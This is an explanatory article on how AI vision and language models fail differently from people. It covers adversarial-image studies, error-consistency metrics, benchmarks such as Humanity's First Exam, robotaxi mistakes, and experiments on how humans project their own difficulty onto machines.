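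Some of the pictures carried changes designed to push ten networks towards the wrong answer. Others carried the same changes flipped upside down, which kept the same amount of distortion but removed nearly all the effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the changes were the right way up. In another condition, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for a picture of an aeroplane, and they picked the one the changes were designed to favour more often than chance.

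The effect was a modest rise in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points, according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from an overlapping team. The changes were large enough to notice, at up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. A separate group of people, who could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, still made slightly more errors with the changes the right way up (13.5% against 8.9%). Some of the original effect may therefore have come from the changes covering important parts of the animal, not from making it look like the wrong one.

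Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two almost identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like a given thing. In the oddest version, they might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Averaged over all sizes of change, people leaned towards the networks' answer by 5 to 7 percentage points.

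With the smallest changes to the pictures, people chose the intended answer 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network that had not been used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable but tiny, and it appeared only because the question had no sensible answer. When people had to name what was in a single altered picture, they made few errors even with the largest changes.

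Veerabadran and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. Training pictures are much poorer than everyday visual experience, and the networks learn only to label pictures, while people use their eyes for many purposes. Most of these networks also have little representation of three-dimensional objects, and signals pass through them in only one direction, while the brain also has many connections running backward.

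Image changes designed with an adversarially trained network can affect people far more. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used versions of one network to alter animal pictures. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. Changes designed with the ordinary network hardly affected their answers. When an adversarially trained version was used to design changes of the same overall size, about 90% of answers differed from the original category. These changes could also steer people to an animal the researchers had chosen 60% of the time, where chance was 11%.

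These changes were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but not compared with the change to the panda picture. Spread evenly, they would alter each pixel by about 8% of the brightness range, or about 20 steps. A dog picture altered that much may contain real traces of a frog, and if it does, a person who answers "frog" isn't clearly wrong.

A similar problem affects tests of machines. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people some of the altered pictures that their best network had misclassified. They estimated that human accuracy, too, would level off near 90%, because some of the pictures no longer matched their original labels.

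Gaziv and colleagues found evidence both for and against the idea that machine errors are alien. The changes that fool an ordinary network have almost no effect on people. But a network of the same design, trained differently, becomes sensitive to changes that people also notice, so machines don't have to differ from people this much. Some mismatch remained even then, because people typically needed changes about twice as strong for the same effect.

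### Can people guess the machine's wrong answer?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could work out what a machine had mistaken a picture for. In the first of eight experiments, 200 people looked at 48 computer-generated patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that the network called a bagel. For each pattern, people saw the network's label beside a random one and tried to "think like a machine". They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

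Later experiments made the task harder, with 48 labels to choose from, pictures resembling television static, and altered handwritten digits. Each time, most people did better than chance, and Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly good guide to machine errors. In one version, they asked people what each picture was without mentioning machines, and got much the same result.

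Dujmović and colleagues objected that counting how many people did better than chance reveals little about how much people agreed with the network. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, anyone who matched the network on two pictures counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched on one. By that measure, 45% of blindfolded people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. The table compares Zhou and Firestone's percentages with the averages Dujmović and colleagues calculated from the same data.

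| Task | People who did better than chance | Average agreement with the network | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Choose one label out of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Match a label to one of eight static-like pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Guess which digit the network took an altered digit for | 89% | 16% | 11% |

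People still agreed with the network more often than chance. To find out why, Dujmović and colleagues changed the other labels people could choose from. One picture contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network called it a volcano with more than 99% confidence. "Volcano" is a good guess when the other labels are random, because volcanoes are orange, but it is much less obvious when they are a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all have an orange glow. With four options, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the alternatives shared the picture's obvious features, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

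This criticism is convincing. People were mostly using colour and shape to rule out silly options, while the network picked one label from a thousand. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues made their own static-like pictures, and people agreed with the networks no more often than expected by chance.

People do respond to some of the cues behind these machine errors, but usually very weakly. A cue that moves a person's forced guess from 50% to 52% can reverse a network's answer. The answer matters most to a passenger or a road worker, so an error can still be a non-humanlike blunder even if some of its causes also affect people slightly.

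### Have larger models fixed the problem?

Larger models have reduced many of these failures but not eliminated them, and the reduction depends heavily on the type of failure. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, with patterned overlays, blur and other corruptions, inserted objects, and artistic renderings. They measured how often these changes made a model get a picture wrong that it had previously got right. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate 13.4 points lower. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate.

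Adding more data alone seems to reduce failures only slowly. If the fitted trend holds, a model trained on 22 billion pictures would still fail about 23% of the time, and eliminating failures would take more than ten million times as much data. Better-chosen data helped more. The best model, from the DINOv2 family, failed 10.3% of the time. Models from another family, SigLIP, nearly matched it, but they had trained on roughly 155 times as many pictures.

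A model can get much better at coping with fog or an odd drawing style while remaining just as easy to attack with deliberate, nearly invisible changes to an image. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three DINOv2 models, the largest with 14 times as many weights as the smallest, and found that size alone gave no protection. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about models that handle both pictures and text, and found that large-scale adversarial training of the part that processes the picture mattered most.

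Scaling up models may also eliminate some errors on ordinary pictures but not others. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the error rates of five series of models to estimate how often they would err if their size and the detail in which they process pictures increased without limit. For perception questions, 72% of the curves fell to nearly zero, but 20% levelled off at an error rate of at least one in five. For reasoning questions, the shares were 53% and 33%. These are extrapolations, and a new design or training method could break the trend.

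Counting is one of the skills that remain difficult for models. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), their counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even as overall scores rose. In an earlier round of the test, every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but trailed another model at perceiving colour.

*An Exam for Active Observers* suggests that one reason is that people look back at a picture repeatedly as they count, while the models it tested appeared to take the picture in once and work from that. A typical mistake was to count five or six objects out of ten and stop. Longer reasoning hardly helped. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs did better, scoring 24.7% to 50.6%, but often failed to detect when a program had gone wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' test of elementary questions,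 too, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

People no longer outperform machines on every test of everyday spatial sense, though. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about how objects are arranged after something has moved. People got 84% right when the movement made no difference to the answer, but only 68.5% when it did. When the movement changed which object was nearer, every wrong answer people gave was the one that had been right before the movement. On judgements that depended on a set distance, people scored 71.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6%, but the comparison is rough because they answered different selections of questions. Forgetting that an object has moved would seem fairly odd if judged against a machine that rarely made that mistake.

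Waymo researchers reported in 2025 that models trained on 500,000 hours of driving got steadily better at predicting traffic and planning a route through it as the computing power used in training grew. The improvement also held in simulations where the model's own actions affected what happened next. However, these results are averages that mostly reflect ordinary traffic, so a model can improve a great deal without getting any better at handling a closure or traffic break that occurs once in a million miles. Waymo's cars were still driving into coned-off lanes in November 2026.

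## How can errors be sorted and measured by how human they are?

Psychologists and safety engineers have long sorted errors, mostly by cause or by how much harm they did. These categories don't show whether an attentive person would have made the same error. Finding that out requires testing people and machines in the same situations and comparing where they go wrong.

### Sorting by cause or consequence

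James Reason, a British psychologist, set out the best-known classification of human error in *Human Error* (1990). A slip is an action that goes wrong as someone carries it out, usually because their attention has wandered. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step. A mistake is a bad plan carried out correctly.

A driver who drifts into a coned-off lane while looking at a phone has made a slip. One who reads the closure sign, forgets it while talking to a passenger and drives in has had a lapse. One who drives in on purpose, thinking the cones are left over from a finished job, has made a mistake. The seven Waymo cars that entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May 2026 were presumably following paths their software had planned, so their errors were also mistakes. Most robotaxi errors would be, because the cars nearly always go where the software sends them. The label "mistake"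 therefore covers both a robotaxi that drives through a row of cones and a careful driver who misreads a confusing sign.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA, has proposed a taxonomy that sorts AI hazards by weaknesses in how an organisation oversaw, designed, maintained or tested its system. The May entries would probably count as failures of design, since Waymo's software may have ranked other hazards above the closure, and of testing, since nobody caught the problem before the cars returned to the freeway. The taxonomy helps a company decide what to fix, but it doesn't separate humanlike errors from non-humanlike ones, because the same weaknesses could also cause a car to brake slightly too late for a child.

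Newer taxonomies for AI models work in much the same way. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines, and assigned a root cause to each of 380 failed attempts by three leading models. The root cause was the earliest error without which the attempt would probably have succeeded. It was classed as perception if the model misread a screenshot it already had, reasoning if the model read the screenshot correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, and interaction if it was anything else, such as never obtaining the screenshot that would have shown the problem. The three groups contain ten narrower causes. One of these, confusion about viewpoint, accounted for 17 failures. For example, a model counted the same person twice because two cameras showed them.

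Under the *TuringSpace* rules, a Waymo car that failed to recognise the construction zone made a perception error, and one that put too much weight on other hazards made a reasoning error. If a car did both, perception is the root cause only if recognising the zone would have kept the car out. Nobody can determine that without rerunning the software. Even then, the root cause would not show how human the error was, because people also misperceive things and set bad priorities. For example, a tired security guard watching several screens might count someone twice.

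Sorting by consequence is even less help here. The closed-lane entries caused no collisions, so Waymo's crash statistics leave them out.

Any of these schemes could include the missing information if investigators also recorded how many competent people made the same error when given the same view and warnings.

### Do machines fail on the tasks people find hard?

One way to measure how humanlike a machine's errors are is to give people and the machine the same tasks, then correlate the share of people who fail each task with the machine's failures. The closer the correlation is to 1, the more the machine tends to fail where people do. Dreyfuss and Raux found a correlation near zero for ChatGPT 3.5 on school mathematics, meaning that how hard people found a problem did not predict whether the model would fail it.

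The share of people who fail a task can mislead because it is an average. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how researchers measure difficulty and found that they often use different methods for people and machines. They use a group's accuracy or disagreement for people, but often use the probabilities a machine assigns to its own answers. A machine has usually also learned from its training data how common each answer is, information that the people are not given.

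Spitzer and colleagues illustrated the problem with ten pictures from a public collection in which people had rated their own confidence as low, medium or high. Three pictures had the same accuracy but very different levels of confidence. On two of those three, the machine's confidence was low while people's was medium to high. People also disagreed with one another about nearly every picture. Ten pictures are too few to show how common this is, but the worry is reasonable. If 20% of people fail a task, it may be slightly tricky for everyone or impossible for one person in five, and the difference matters a lot when the comparison is with a competent driver.

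Correlation also works badly on human-easy tasks. If nobody fails any of them, human difficulty is the same for every task, so the machine's failures can't correlate with it. Mixing in harder tasks solves that problem but can hide the blunders. For example, if a machine fails exactly as often as people do on 500 tasks that 2% of people fail and 500 that 40% fail, the correlation is 1. Adding five tasks that no person ever fails and the machine always fails lowers the correlation only to 0.93, so anyone who saw that number alone would be reassured that the machine fails much as people do.

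### Rating how reasonable an error is

Two wrong answers to the same question can differ in how reasonable they are. Someone looking at a blurry picture of a wolf might reasonably mistake it for a dog, but not for a teapot. A measure of difficulty doesn't distinguish between these errors, so some researchers ask people how reasonable an error is, as Dreyfuss and Raux did with a chatbot's answers.

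The same method could work for driving. Raters would watch a recording of a robotaxi approaching a road closure, pause it just before the car enters, and say what they would do next. Pausing there matters because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

Raters can still be wrong about what people do. Koopman and Exponent studied the same Cruise crash and disagreed about whether an attentive driver might have failed to react when the Nissan hit the woman. Testing a few dozen attentive drivers in a simulation of the crash would be a better way to settle this than collecting more opinions.

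### Error consistency

A third method ignores how reasonable the errors look and checks whether two decision-makers err on the same cases. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing people with image-recognition networks, adapting a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters. They call it error consistency, and its formula is

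k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two decision-makers agree on a case if both get it right or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. The calculation has to remove expected agreement because two very accurate decision-makers agree most of the time just by both being right.

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90 of 100 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so expected agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 90 pictures, k = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In that case they share five of their ten errors, compared with the one expected by chance.

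| Errors in common, out of 10 each | Observed agreement | k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) offer a more intuitive way to interpret k in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two classifiers are equally accurate, k is the share of cases on which one would have to copy the other's result to produce that much agreement, assuming it handled the rest independently. For example, k would be 0.44 for two equally accurate students if one copied the other's result on 44% of the questions and worked independently on the rest.

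The value of k doesn't depend on what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a wolf for a dog and a network mistakes it for a teapot, this counts as agreement because both are wrong. Error consistency therefore measures only one part of an error profile, which is which inputs produce errors. A machine could in principle have a k of 1 with people and still give a bizarre answer every time it was wrong.

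### What did the comparisons find?

In the 2020 experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Some pictures were line drawings or black silhouettes. Others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues compared the results with those of 16 standard networks.

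On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average k was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored slightly higher with people, at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. Networks with quite different designs were making similar errors, which were almost unrelated to the errors people made.

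If that also holds for driving, using one company's vision system as a backup for another's would prevent fewer blunders than one might hope. Geirhos and colleagues similarly point out that combining networks works best when their errors are independent.

By 2025, newer models were agreeing more with people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests how well models handle pictures unlike those in their training data, reported values of k between 0.15 and 0.45 and concluded that the differences were still large. These values can't be compared directly with those from 2020, because the pictures were different and k depends on how accurate people and models are on them. They also predate the current generation of models.

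### Why k is hard to interpret

k only partly separates agreement from accuracy, although Geirhos and colleagues described it as separating the two. Two decision-makers that differ in accuracy can't make all the same errors, which limits how high their k can be. In the 2020 silhouette experiment, people were right 75% of the time on average and networks 54%. Even if the networks had erred on every silhouette that people got wrong, their k with people could not have exceeded about 0.56. Two people are usually closer in accuracy, so their k can be higher.

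The limit becomes severe on easy tasks. Suppose a person is right 99% of the time and a machine 90%. Even if the machine makes every error the person makes, k is only 0.17. If the person is never wrong, k is zero, whatever the machine gets wrong.

On the visual tests in *An Exam for Active Observers*, people averaged 96% and GPT-5.5 averaged 11%, so k between them can't be higher than about 0.01. It would be that low even if the model had failed every item that people failed, so here a k near zero doesn't mean that their errors are unrelated, as it normally would. The 85-point gap in accuracy is much better evidence that the model's failures were non-humanlike.

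Klein and colleagues recommend using tasks that people get right about half the time, because k can then be read as the share of copied responses, regardless of the machine's accuracy. This is good advice for scientists studying whether machines see as people do, but it doesn't help in studying non-humanlike blunders, which by definition happen on tasks that nearly everyone gets right.

Small samples are another problem. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with a known k and found that even with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and machines in an influential 2021 study by Geirhos and others. Klein and colleagues suggest testing each decision-maker on at least 1,000 cases, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

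They then reanalysed the 2021 study, which compared 52 models with small groups of people, typically four to six, on distorted pictures. The main result, that people agreed more with each other than with the models, held up. The ranking of the models was much less secure, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, any of the top ten could have been second by this measure. A company claiming its vision system is slightly more humanlike than a rival's would need much more data than most published studies have.

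### Humanity's First Exam

The more direct approach for tasks that people find easy is to measure how often machines fail them. Kelly and colleagues did this in Humanity's First Exam, which Google published on November 24, 2026. They started with social-media posts that mocked AI models for elementary errors and expanded these into 500 trial questions. From these, they identified 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects or basic arithmetic, and wrote new questions for each so that no model could have seen them.

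At least one of five models had to fail a new question at least once in four tries. The researchers used two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5 in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to judge that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that it would be absurd for a leading model to fail it. The last requirement is a simple rating of how reasonable an error would be.

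The process produced 321 questions. The final exam uses 136 of them, each with three close variants, for a total of 544. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Models could not search the web or run code.

The five best models, which got 96% to 98% on a single try, averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter score required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries. All five models solved every family at least once, so they could solve them all but didn't do so reliably. The weakest of the 18 models got 18.6% of families right every time.

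Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter score. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). The errors must therefore have been concentrated in a few families. This makes them easier to find and fix than random errors, but someone who needs one of those tasks will see the model fail repeatedly.

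Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. These included mistakes about position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Visual errors were common partly because 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include a picture, but their share of the wrong answers was still higher than the share of questions with pictures.

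### How easy were the questions for people?

The best models were more accurate than the people who checked the exam. Faisal reports that every original question in the final set had to get a correct answer from at least three of four human raters, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. The comparison is rough because the models also answered the variants, but the score is striking because researchers had picked questions that people find easy and models had failed.

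Four raters are too few to show that nearly everyone gets a question right. A question that one person in four gets wrong would still pass the check 74% of the time. Many people may therefore fail some of the exam's questions, and a model that fails one of those hasn't made a non-humanlike blunder. Raters may also have been careless rather than confused, and a person who miscounts mugs out of boredom would probably count them correctly if it mattered. Identifying the non-humanlike failures would require measuring each question's human failure rate in a much larger group, preferably one with a reason to concentrate.

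SimpleBench, an older test of everyday reasoning with more than 200 questions, has a similar weakness. Its human baseline is 83.7%, the average score of nine people. The team used to say on its website that people outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed that out. Many of the questions can't have been easy for people, given their average score, and some were trick questions.

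### Why it matters that models had already failed

Because every original question in Humanity's First Exam had already stumped a model, the scores can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A model that gets one everyday question in 1,000 wrong may do terribly on an exam built entirely from questions it got wrong, even though an ordinary user would hardly ever see it fail. Choosing questions this way is still a sensible method for finding weaknesses.

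Some questions may also have been selected because models happened to get them wrong. Five models tried each question four times, for a total of 20 attempts. If every model had a 3% chance of getting a particular question wrong on any try, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one wrong answer. If new models then get that question right 97% of the time, they haven't necessarily improved.

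The choice of questions may also affect comparisons between companies. Of the five models used to choose them, four came from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit their predecessors' weak spots, the exam contains more questions that target the weak spots of Gemini and Claude models than those of GPT models. OpenAI's models took the top two places. They may be better at these tasks, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether the selection helped them.

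*HumanSightBench* avoids the problem by choosing questions based on what people can do, regardless of what models fail. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of visual task, from reading text to tracking objects. The researchers removed ambiguous questions and checked that the picture contained the evidence needed to answer. A model's failure rate on such a test is a fairer estimate of how often it fails at that kind of task. The estimate still depends on which tasks the researchers thought to include. Someone listing easy driving tasks in 2020 probably wouldn't have added "don't overtake a police car that is swerving across all the lanes".

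### Severity and rare events

None of these measures accounts for harm. When researchers calculate k or an exam score, miscounting coffee mugs counts as much as driving over a person. They could weight each error by the harm it did, but the closed-lane entries would then get no weight because nobody was hurt. Weighting by the harm an error could have done is more sensible, though someone would have to estimate how likely a road worker was to be standing in the lane. A few terrible possibilities would dominate the total, so the result would depend heavily on those estimates.

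Rare errors are just as easy to miss. If a person and a robotaxi each handle a million traffic situations, make 1,000 errors each and share 500 of them, their k is 0.499. If the robotaxi also drives into five closed lanes that the person avoids, k falls only to 0.498. No realistic study could detect that change, but a robotaxi driving into five closed lanes in a day would alarm regulators.

Repeating each question a few times, as in Humanity's First Exam, doesn't catch rare failures either. A machine that fails once in 1,000 tries would get 16 in a row right more than 98% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi enters fewer than one closure in 1,000, a company would need to test it on about 3,000 closures without it entering any. The closures would have to be varied, since 3,000 runs past the same row of cones would show only that the car can handle that row.

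Calling any entry non-humanlike would also require knowing how rarely attentive people make the same error, which ordinary traffic records can't show. A driving simulator study could measure this, but the volunteers would need to meet the closures unexpectedly during long, dull drives, because people who know the study is about cones will watch for them.

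## Why does a mistake on an easy task look like proof of incompetence?

A teacher who can't add fractions is probably bad at algebra too. Nearly everyone who can do algebra can add fractions, so the mistake is strong evidence of low ability. Failing at olympiad problems would be much weaker evidence, because good teachers fail at them too.

Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people judge machines the way they judge people, even when a machine's mistakes follow a quite different pattern. They call this human projection, the assumption that what is easy or similar for people is easy or similar for a machine.

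The model starts with how people judge each other. A person's chance of succeeding at a task rises with their ability in the field and falls with the task's difficulty. The model also assumes that a failure is stronger evidence of low ability if the task was easy, and that a success is stronger evidence of high ability if the task was hard. Examiners make much the same assumptions when they score standardised tests.

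Projection comes in when someone judges a machine without knowing which tasks are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that this person assumes as

assumed difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the person knows exactly which tasks are hard for the machine. At λ = 1, they go entirely by which tasks are hard for people. Someone who knows very little about the machine will have a λ close to 1, because they have little else to go on.

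### A worked example

Suppose an agent, either a person or a machine, is equally likely to be strong or weak. On an easy task, strong agents fail 1% of the time and weak agents 20%. If 100 of each try it, on average one strong agent and 20 weak ones will fail. An agent that fails therefore has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being strong.

On a hard task, strong agents fail 40% of the time and weak agents 80%. If 100 of each attempt it, strong agents account for 40 of the 120 failures, so an agent that fails once has a 33% chance of being strong.

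But suppose the agent is a machine whose chance of failing doesn't depend on how hard a task is for humans. A strong machine fails 10% of the time on every task, and a weak one 30%. After one failure, there is a 25% chance that the machine is strong, however easy the task looked. The table also gives the chances after a success.

| Task | Strong agents fail | Weak agents fail | Chance of being strong after a failure | Chance of being strong after a success |
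|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with human failure rates | 1% | 20% | 5% | 55% |
| Hard, with human failure rates | 40% | 80% | 33% | 75% |
| Any, with the machine's failure rates | 10% | 30% | 25% | 56% |

Someone who sees this machine fail an easy task, and judges it by human failure rates, will think it has a 5% chance of being strong when the real chance is 25%. They calculate correctly but wrongly assume that a strong machine would fail such a task only 1% of the time, as a strong person would. The failure should still lower their estimate, but from 50% to 25%.

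The error grows when people predict how the machine will do on other tasks. Judging by human failure rates, they will expect it to succeed at a hard task only 22% of the time, but it will actually succeed 75% of the time.

Projection can also make people trust a machine too much. If the machine succeeds at a hard task, the same person will think it has a 75% chance of being strong and will expect it to fail only 6% of easy tasks. It will actually fail 19% of them, about three times as many. A passenger impressed by how well the Waymo car braked in Santa Monica might assume it would also recognise a row of cones, but the braking is poor evidence of that.

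### When would the inference be right?

A mistake on an easy task is good evidence of how the machine will do on that same task. A robotaxi that has driven through cones may well do it again, whether or not the mistake is evidence of how well it changes lanes.

People are right to infer low general ability from one easy mistake if good machines rarely make that mistake and bad ones often do. In Humanity's First Exam, for example, the five best models fell short on about 14% of the question families, while the weakest fell short on about 81%. If a model were equally likely to be one of the five best or the weakest, seeing it fall short on one family would cut the chance that it was one of the best from 50% to about 15%. This inference compares machines with other machines, so it doesn't require assuming that machines fail like people.

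The cause of the mistake matters too. A robotaxi that missed the cones because its cameras had stopped working would be unsafe everywhere. But many chatbots used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry", and that mistake is very different. Software splits text into chunks called tokens before a language model receives it, so the model doesn't get words letter by letter. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper on whether language models have minds, therefore treats the mistake as a by-product of how the model takes in text, which makes it poor evidence of a general weakness in reasoning.

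People use the same underlying abilities for easy and hard tasks, so a person's failure at one is evidence about how well they would do at the other. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that current models lack some of these abilities, such as monitoring their own thinking and applying common sense. This makes our intuitions badly wrong about how a model's performance carries over from one task to another.

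### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

On Dreyfuss and Raux's maths problems, ChatGPT 3.5 performed much like the machine in the worked example. Even among the easiest tenth of the problems, which people got right about 95% of the time, it failed roughly a fifth.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict a randomly chosen person's. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. They earned a small bonus for accuracy.

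Participants put ChatGPT's success rate at 80% on average, which was almost exactly right. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems, which was too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was too low. They expected a random person's success rate to fall from 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest.

The predictions explained 39% of the variation in how well people did on different problems, but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a single right or wrong answer is harder to predict than an average. ChatGPT answered each problem once, whereas the human result for each problem was an average over about 40 people.

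How hard a task is for humans affected participants' predictions about ChatGPT roughly half as much as their predictions about people. Participants may have projected only partly, or they may have thought that ChatGPT was better at maths. To check the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Difficulty affected these participants' predictions about people almost exactly as much as it affected other participants' predictions about ChatGPT.

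Next, participants predicted how an agent would do on one of the hardest problems, saw how it had done on a different problem that was either very easy or very hard, and then revised their prediction. In this part, 231 people judged a person and 809 judged ChatGPT.

As the model predicts, ChatGPT lost more credit for failing an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more for solving a hard problem than an easy one. Surprisingly, the difference was larger after successes (about 13 percentage points) than after failures (about 5), so success on a hard problem misled people more than failure on an easy one. These figures come from multiplying the estimated effect of difficulty by the gap in difficulty between the easy and hard problems.

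Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this may be partly because participants were always predicting how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem. A failure on another hard problem is direct evidence that it will fail this one, which may partly offset the extra loss of confidence caused by a failure on an easy problem. Someone predicting how it would do on an easy problem might react more strongly to an easy mistake.

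### Choosing between a person and a machine

In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, people may never stop projecting, even after they have seen a machine at work for a while. Suppose a firm that projects completely tries a machine only on hard tasks. If the machine beats people at those, the firm concludes that it is more able than people and must also beat them at easy tasks, so it gives the machine every task. If the machine does worse than people, the firm stops using it. Using the machine only for hard tasks is therefore never a stable choice, even when it would be the most profitable one. A firm that never tries the machine is also stuck, because it gets no evidence that could change its mind.

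To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a person or an AI. After each choice, participants learned whether the answer was right. Half the problems were easy, and people solved 78% of those while the AI solved 66%. On the hard half, people solved 23% and the AI again solved 66%. The researchers had chosen the problems to produce this pattern. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI.

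For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a humanlike logo and typed out its sample answers. For the other 58, it was a "black box" with no humanlike description in the instructions. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people in the Morgan group made the best choice (55%, compared with 73%).

These results support only a weaker version of the theory. If everyone projected completely, nobody would make the mixed choice, but most participants in both groups did. The benefit of neutral framing is also uncertain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, it reduced the share who gave everything to the AI but did not increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they ran the second, smaller sample with the problems labelled "grade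 school" and "high school".

Neutral framing also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start. Before making any of the 60 decisions, participants expected Morgan to solve 89% of the easy problems and the black box to solve 75%. These lower expectations could explain why fewer people gave everything to the black box, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for them.

At these success rates, the best choice would get 14.4 of the final 20 problems right on average. Giving everything to the AI would get 13.2, a fairly small loss, while giving everything to people would get only 10.1. A participant who rejected the AI outright because it kept failing grade-school problems would have lost over three times as much as one who gave it everything.

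### Useless answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux's third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey chooses from a stock of answers that people have checked, giving the one whose question it rates most similar to the user's. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a sensible answer to a different question.

For example, two users asked which car seat was best. One got advice about where in the car to install a seat, and the other got advice about brands of baby food. Both answers were useless, but a person might misunderstand the question and give the first, while hardly anyone would give the second.

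The researchers found five such pairs of real exchanges. Parents gave the two answers in each pair the same median rating for usefulness, but rated one misunderstanding as more reasonable than the other.

Then 905 people who had children, were expecting one or were trying to conceive each saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were the more reasonable of each pair for 451 participants and the less reasonable for the other 454. Confidence in Dewey fell 80% more in the second group, and trust fell 75% more. When participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a list of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the others.

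Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. That is only about 15 people versus six, so the evidence about real use is much weaker than the evidence about trust. Anthis and colleagues measured reliance in a different setting and found no significant effect of this kind.

The answers in each pair were matched on median usefulness, but the more reasonable one had a higher average in all five pairs, by a mean of 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. No single difference was statistically significant, but about 26 people rated each answer, too few to rule out small differences. The researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, and a gap this small may explain some of the large drop in trust but is unlikely to explain all of it.

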